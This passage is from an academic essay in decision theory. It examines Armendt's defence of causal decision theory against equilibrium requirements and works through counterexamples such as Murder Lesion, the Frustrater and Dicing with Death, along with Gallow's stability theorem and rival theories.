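Armendt's first objection to requiring equilibrium is that deliberation takes time and effort. An offer may expire, or a player may have an hour to make a move. In the table, the citizen has gone through ten rounds and still thinks shooting is slightly better. If each further round took even a little time or effort, she could reasonably stop. Armendt quotes Skyrms's remark that someone who runs out of time is no more likely to have ended up with a worse response than a better one, unless they have special knowledge. Their current expected utilities are the best estimate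 they have.

Joyce can accept most of this. Full Information covers only freely available evidence, so someone who has run out of time does not violate it, and Armendt expects Joyce to agree that such a person may act before reaching equilibrium. Joyce and Armendt still disagree about someone who could have kept reflecting without losing anything but didn't bother. Arntzenius's requirement applies even when further reflection has drawbacks, though he intends it for ideally rational people.

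Armendt also doubts that people could find the equilibrium outside very simple problems. Even in Joyce's example, the citizen needs to know how common the lesion is and how often people with and without it shoot. She also has to decide which of these probabilities to hold fixed as her beliefs change. If she held the two shooting rates fixed, her equilibrium probability of shooting would be 27.5% instead of 32%. People facing real problems rarely have such precise numbers, and someone who must hold exactly the right beliefs before acting may never be entitled to act.

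With more than two acts, deliberation may not lead to equilibrium. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists if the agent's rule for changing beliefs is continuous, but the agent may not be able to reach it. Armendt cites work by Greg Lauro and Simon Huttegger on this. For example, suppose three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a circle. An infallible predictor has put $1 in the box it expects you to take, $2 in the next box round, and nothing in the third. You are in equilibrium if you are equally likely to take each box. Suppose you start with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for A, B and C, and use Joyce's rule. They change to 40%, 33% and 27%, then to roughly 38%, 37% and 25%, and then to 33%, 42% and 25%. The box you are most likely to take keeps changing, going round the circle, and you drift further from equilibrium.

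Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, discuss a different difficulty, which is that the decision problem leaves some of the main features of deliberation undetermined. None of this matters much to Armendt, because his agents can use the theory whether or not they are heading for equilibrium. It is more serious for anyone who says only equilibrium beliefs can justify a choice.

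### Is the duty to look part of causal decision theory?

The blackjack player is not a counterexample to Armendt's view that an agent should do what looks best on her current beliefs. Taking another card looks better to her than standing, but looking first is also an option, and it can be better still. Suppose that the right decision is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and looking reduces her utility by c. Taking a card is then worth 0.6, standing is worth 0.4, and looking first is worth 1 − c. Causal decision theory therefore recommends looking if c is less than 0.4, without needing an extra rule. Armendt suggests treating deliberation likewise, as an act whose expected utility one compares with that of acting now.

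This reply works less well for Murder Lesion. On the citizen's initial beliefs, shooting at once is worth 2. Deliberating further would not help her avoid shooting if she has the lesion, because most people who end up shooting have it. If 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the others still shot after deliberating, leaving the decision to her later self would be worth 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4. So on her initial beliefs, she should shoot at once rather than deliberate.

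Joyce would say that she shouldn't rely on those beliefs, because they leave out something she can easily tell about herself. That seems right, but it is a criticism of her beliefs. She should be more than 20% confident that she has the lesion, whatever she goes on to do. Full Information therefore looks like a rule about using evidence, which one can add to a theory of how to choose given one's beliefs. But Joyce thinks it is already part of causal decision theory, since the theory requires people to act on their best information about what their acts would cause.

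Armendt's view lets us criticise someone who shoots without reflecting, because she neglected evidence she could easily have obtained, and still say that she chose correctly given what she believed. This makes his concession about Mary easier to accept. It also means that causal decision theory, as he understands it, is only part of an account of what a rational person would do in her position.

### "Just pick"

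People who know how these problems work can skip most of the deliberation. If they can see that it would end in a tie, Armendt suggests that they "just pick" one of the options. He thinks all three accounts can endorse this. Joyce already says that people in equilibrium should pick. Arntzenius prefers the mixed act, but Armendt thinks any way of breaking a tie is as good as another. Armendt can recommend picking as a shortcut to a choice his theory would allow after longer deliberation.

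This is slightly awkward for Armendt, because if the citizen chooses to refrain while she still thinks shooting is worth 2, she goes against his advice to follow her current beliefs. The best answer is probably that recognising the problem changes her beliefs. If she can foresee that free reflection would make her 25% confident that she has the lesion, she should be 25% confident already. Armendt doesn't claim that people will always recognise when the heuristic applies, and he thinks many will need to deliberate for a couple of steps first.

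With more than two options, picking at random can be a mistake, because deliberation may rule some of them out before it reaches equilibrium. For example, Eells and Harper's problem has three acts and a predictor who forecasts only whether the agent will choose C. If the predictor is infallible, there are two stable equilibria, one where the agent is certain to choose B and another where B has dropped out and she is equally likely to choose A or C. Which one she reaches depends on where she starts. Arntzenius says that an ideally rational person would be in the equilibrium with the highest utility, but here both have a utility of 3. Someone who picked from all three acts just because the problem was unstable could easily pick one that deliberation would have ruled out. Armendt accepts that in complex problems people may need other heuristics to exclude such options before picking.

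### Should deliberation settle on one option?

Ahmed and Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on one option rather than end in a tie. Wedgwood describes practical reasoning as reasoning in which people form or revise their choices and intentions. He thinks refraining is the only rational choice in the Psychopath Button, although it is not ratifiable. Those who share that intuition will not be satisfied with a theory that permits pressing the button after enough deliberation.

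Ties are common, though, and a shopper hasn't reasoned badly if she can't find a reason to prefer one of two identical tins. The man's tie in Death in Damascus is unusually hard to leave, because leaning towards either city makes the other look better. Gallow presses this point against Joyce in the book review *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. According to Gallow, Joyce answers that picking is "inherently arational". The man has finished reasoning by then, so he no longer responds to changes in the acts' utilities. Schwarz agrees, in *Dicing with death*, that if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie.

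This is harder for Armendt than for Joyce. In a comment on Schwarz's post about problems without equilibria, Gallow notes that on a view like Armendt's, a man who is confident that he will go to Aleppo is not permitted to go there. Joyce avoids this result by judging both cities from equilibrium, where they tie. Armendt has to say that only the man's beliefs at the end of deliberation count, so what he learns from having picked comes too late to matter. That is reasonable if he can no longer turn back. But if he notices on the road that he is going to Aleppo and still has time to return, Armendt's theory implies that he should turn back.

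## Checking the method on harder cases: safe options, coin tosses and changing advice

Armendt says his paper does not address other objections to causal decision theory, though he hopes it makes room for better discussions of them. Some of the hardest take an unstable problem and add an option that looks sensible but never has the highest causal expected utility. Any claim here about how his method handles these objections is inferred from what he says about Mary and the man in Damascus.

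### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an agent who can take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope contains $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, and a reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people has decided how to divide it:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
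| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected utilities of A and B add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the only rational choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly, people who take a box get $7.50 on average.

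They also give a more realistic example, in which a commuter can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. Commuters think alike, so whichever highway this commuter takes is probably the slow one.

The Frustrater is harder for Armendt than Murder Lesion. According to the Simple Response, the intuition about Mary comes from a later stage of her deliberation, when the theory supports it. In the Frustrater, the theory never favours the envelope. If the agent becomes sure that she will take it, she thinks each box probably holds $50. In equilibrium, she is equally likely to take A or B and certain not to take the envelope. The envelope is therefore one of the options that Armendt would have people exclude before they "just pick".

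Causal decision theorists have a standard reply when people who ignore their advice end up richer. One-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has left them more money, and they would have done better still by taking both boxes. Spencer and Wells use a variant of the Frustrater to show that this reply doesn't always work. An agent presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other nothing, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor tries to put the $100 behind the button she won't press, but it is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and only 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Whichever button she presses, she would get $5 more by pressing it with her right hand, so the causal theory never recommends using her left. Yet right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50, and the standard reply can't explain the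 difference because both groups have the same $105 available.

Spencer and Wells note that the causal theory would favour the envelope if the agent could first decide whether to take it or give it up, because she expects to do badly with the boxes. A critic can still ask why she should later follow advice that she would pay now to avoid. Spencer makes the difficulty worse by adding an offer of $35 not to face the Frustrater at all. If the agent expects to take a box, the causal theory recommends accepting the offer, although she could have had $40 by going in and taking the envelope.

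### Is it only risk aversion?

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) suggests that people prefer the envelope because they dislike risk. The ordinary formula gives a certain $50 and an even chance of $100 the same value. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's formula, which starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. To represent a cautious agent, he squares the probability.

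Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 25% likely for each box. Box A then gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100. Its ordinary expected utility is 50, but its risk-weighted utility is

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25,

so the envelope is better.

Solomon doesn't take a side on whether this kind of caution is rational. Causal decision theorists can adopt Buchak's formula if they think it is, or say that the Frustrater only exposes a familiar mistake if they think it isn't. Armendt could take the second option without changing his theory, and it would give him an explanation of the intuition to replace the one he used for Mary.

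This explanation has limits. If the agent is sure the predictor expected her to take the envelope, she knows each box holds $50, so even a very cautious agent should take a box. When Solomon adds deliberation to the model, with a 90% accurate predictor, the agent reaches an equilibrium in which she is about 85% likely to take the envelope but thinks all three options are equally good, whereas Spencer and Wells wanted the envelope to be required.

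Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, double the money in the boxes to $200 and leave the envelope at $40. They think the intuition in favour of the envelope is just as strong in this case. But with Solomon's squared probabilities, at least one box is always worth 50 or more, so his cautious agent would never take the envelope. If people still prefer it, they must be more averse to risk than this agent or influenced by something else.

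Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, defends the causal theory differently, arguing that the counterexample fails if evidence can be unspecific (roughly, too vague to support exact probabilities). Armendt could not simply add this argument to his own defence, because the Simple Response relies on evaluating acts by the beliefs people actually have, and Borchert rejects the idea that decision theory need only consider those beliefs.

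### Dicing with Death

Solomon says risk aversion cannot explain another counterexample, Ahmed's Dicing with Death. In this version of the Damascus story, the man can pay a small fee to let a coin toss decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will use the coin but not how it will land. Death will almost certainly be waiting if the man chooses a city himself, while using the coin gives him an even chance of surviving. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use it.

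If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the expected utilities of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so the causal theory never recommends it. The case has the same structure as the Frustrater, but the coin is not a safe option. The man could die whichever option he takes, so caution gives him no special reason to toss.

Armendt comes closest to this case in a footnote. He calls tossing a coin "a good idea, perhaps", but then supposes that Death would notice and hunt the man down. He also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. That is a fair reply to someone who adds a coin to the original story, but Ahmed's man has one from the start. And if Death can foresee how the man will pick but not how the coin will land, the coin differs from other tie-breaks in a way that Armendt's account would miss.

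Schwarz argues in *Dicing with death* that a lot depends on this assumption. He supposes that someone who follows the causal theory ends up undecided between the cities and breaks the tie somehow. The table gives the average results for him and for a follower of the evidential theory:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
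| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential theory does better only if Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin will land. Schwarz thinks that the causal theory doesn't really recommend indecision in this case because, as in the original story, going straight to either city looks better. Tossing the coin also looks better than indecision. But if the man becomes sure he will toss it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and he could save the fee by just going to one, so he has no equilibrium to reach.

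Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose using the coin would cost the man his arms. Once he is fairly sure he will use it, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with his arms intact. Schwarz suggests that people favour the coin partly because they assume that some option must be rational, and going to either city clearly isn't. He considers saying that decision theory gives no advice here, or adding a rule for choosing among states that are not equilibria. Deciding to use the coin is the best such state by his measure.

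Armendt can't use either suggestion as it stands. His theory applies whether or not an equilibrium exists, so it always recommends something, but it never recommends using the coin. A rule that favoured the coin would be another adornment to the theory.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts that advice and tries to explain away the intuition against it. (The PhilSci Archive lists the paper as a 2025 deposit, but it is Lu's 2018 undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics.) Lu doubts that Death could foresee how the man will pick. If Death simulated the man's deliberation, the simulation would end in the same tie, and Death would not learn how the man would break it. This argument seems too quick, because a more complete simulation could include whatever breaks the tie, such as a habit of choosing the first city that comes to mind.

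Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. One watches the kicker's movements, so a device that randomises the kick at the last moment would help the kicker. The other chooses which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the device would be useless against him because he has already chosen. Someone who agrees with Ahmed will want the device against both goalkeepers, since kickers score 1% of the time without it and half the time with it. The comparison makes the disagreement clear, but it is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

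Armendt's most consistent answer to both counterexamples is probably to accept what the theory recommends. When the man has to choose, he thinks one of the cities gives him at least as good a chance as the coin would, without his having to pay. But Armendt would then be asking people to give up a strong intuition, and he didn't have to ask that in Mary's case once she had noticed what she was about to do.

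### Advice that changes when you take it

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow objects to the instability itself. He thinks that if a theory permits an act, it should still permit the act once you decide to do it. Unstable advice fails this test because the theory permits the man to go to Aleppo only until he decides to go there, and Gallow thinks that isn't a real permission.

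Armendt considers a similar worry in a footnote. He replies that a change in the theory's advice is an update in light of new information, not a retraction. An adviser who changes his advice as relevant news comes in may be a good one, unlike a bad adviser who keeps wavering for no reason. Armendt admits, though, that "at some point" you will stop listening.

This answers the charge that the theory contradicts itself. It doesn't fully answer Gallow, because in these cases the new information that changes the advice is that you are taking it. If a guide sends you down the left-hand path and calls you back after hearing of a flood, you have no reason to complain. But if you know he will call you back from either path as soon as you set off, you may doubt that he is any use. Armendt can say that the guide is right each time about which path looks safer. He can add that no guide could do better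 when setting off down a path is itself evidence that it is less safe, though Gallow thinks a better theory could improve on this advice.

Gallow's Three Doors shows what someone can lose by acting early. Door P pays $100 and door X costs you $100. Door Q pays $101 if an infallible predictor expected you to choose X, and otherwise nothing. If you are more than 99% sure that you will choose X, the causal theory recommends Q. But if you choose Q, you will get nothing. According to the Simple Response, the advice was right given your beliefs, and it will change to P once you realise that you are about to choose Q. One can add that you should not have been so sure that you would choose the worst door. Gallow wants a theory that recommends P from the start, because X is obviously out of the question and P beats Q if you don't choose X.

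### The price of stable advice

Gallow proves that stable theories have a drawback of their own. He calls a theory stable if it ranks options using only how good each act would be in each state and how likely each state is given each act. Such a theory ignores how likely you are to choose each act, so its advice doesn't change as you become more inclined towards one of them. Evidential decision theory is one example.

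The drawback is having to give up a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Suppose your choice between A and B has no effect on whether E is true, and that A and B are equally rational supposing E is false. The principle says that you can then rank A and B as you would supposing E is true. For example, if a bet will never be settled should the world end tonight, you can decide whether to take it by supposing that the world won't end.

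Gallow shows that no stable theory can satisfy this principle together with two assumptions. One is that an option is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. The other is that, for risk-neutral people, a stable theory treats expected amounts like known ones.

His proof uses a problem like this one. Whatever you choose, there is a 10% chance that A pays 1 and B pays 0. Otherwise, an infallible predictor has put 1 in the option you don't choose and 0 in the one you do. In the first case, A is better. In the second, the two options are in exactly the same position, so a stable theory must rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.

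If you choose A, you should expect A to pay 0.1 and B to pay 0.9. If you choose B, you should expect A to pay 1 and B to pay 0. Gallow shows that, given the principle, adding the same number to both payoffs for a given choice, or multiplying both by the same positive number, makes no difference. So we can subtract 0.1 from both payoffs for choosing A and then divide them by 0.8, which leaves 0 for A and 1 for B. The options are now in exactly the same position, so a stable theory must rank them equally, but it has already ranked A higher.

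Orthodox causal decision theory avoids the contradiction because it takes into account how likely you are to choose each option. A and B tie overall when you are about 56% likely to choose A. At that probability, B looks better than A supposing the 10% chance fails, so you can't use the principle to ignore that possibility.

This gives Armendt a new argument for adding nothing to causal decision theory, because the orthodox theory satisfies the Sure Thing Principle. Arntzenius's theory is stable, so by Gallow's result it violates the principle. The theories of Skyrms and Joyce are not stable in Gallow's sense, because their advice can depend on the agent's initial leanings, but Gallow says that they violate the principle too.

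But the theorem doesn't show that the principle is worth more than stability. Gallow himself concludes that people who want stable advice must learn to do without it. The argument also doesn't favour Armendt's account of what people should do after unlimited deliberation, since someone who follows his method to equilibrium ends up with the same options as someone who follows Joyce's.

### Other theories

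Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, propose functional decision theory, under which agents should ask what would happen if their decision procedure had a different output. Death can predict the man's choice because Death in effect runs a copy of the man's decision procedure. If the procedure selected Aleppo, Death's copy would have selected it too, and the man would die there. If survival is worth $1,000 and using the coin costs $1, each city is worth nothing and the coin is worth $499, so he should use the coin. Under causal decision theory, at least one city is worth $500 or more.

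Soares and Levinstein admit that the theory is incomplete. It needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and of when two procedures are similar enough to count as copies. The theory also recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, so it won't suit people who became causal decision theorists because they wanted to take both.

Gallow's own theory is meant to let people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. The theory, which he defends in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), compares options by how much better or worse each would be than the other on the supposition that you choose it. David James Barnett, who defends a similar theory, calls this quantity graded ratifiability. With an infallible predictor, someone who chooses box A would have done $40 better with the envelope,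 while someone who chooses the envelope would have done only $10 better with box A, so the envelope ranks higher. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $1,000 better on either supposition, so it ranks higher too. In Murder Lesion, on the illustrative numbers used earlier, shooting and refraining each come out worse than the other by 6, so they tie.

Borchert and Spencer object that Gallow's theory gives the wrong answer when the boxes contain $200. Someone who chooses the envelope would then have got $60 more from a box, so the theory recommends a box. They see no reason why doubling the money should matter, since the predictor is just as good at frustrating people as before.

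They then combine this problem with Newcomb's. The agent can take box A, box B or the envelope for free, or she can pay $20 for the envelope. The boxes contain $200 between them, divided as before, and a second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected her to pay. Paying is a sign that the envelope holds more money, but she would find the same amount if she took it for free. So Borchert and Spencer think that anyone who favours taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should say it is rational to take the envelope without paying.

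None of the theories they examine recommends taking the free envelope. If the predictors are infallible, the evidential theory values a box at $0, the free envelope at $40 and the paid envelope at $60, so it recommends paying. Spencer's own earlier theory does too. The causal theory recommends a box, because one of them is always worth at least $60 more than the free envelope, and Gallow's theory also recommends a box. Averaging the causal and evidential values doesn't help, whatever their weights. If the evidential value gets more than half the weight, paying is better than taking the envelope for free. Otherwise, one of the boxes is better than the free envelope.

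Armendt's method avoids this difficulty because it never recommends the envelope in the Frustrater. Someone who follows it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and pick A or B in the combined problem.
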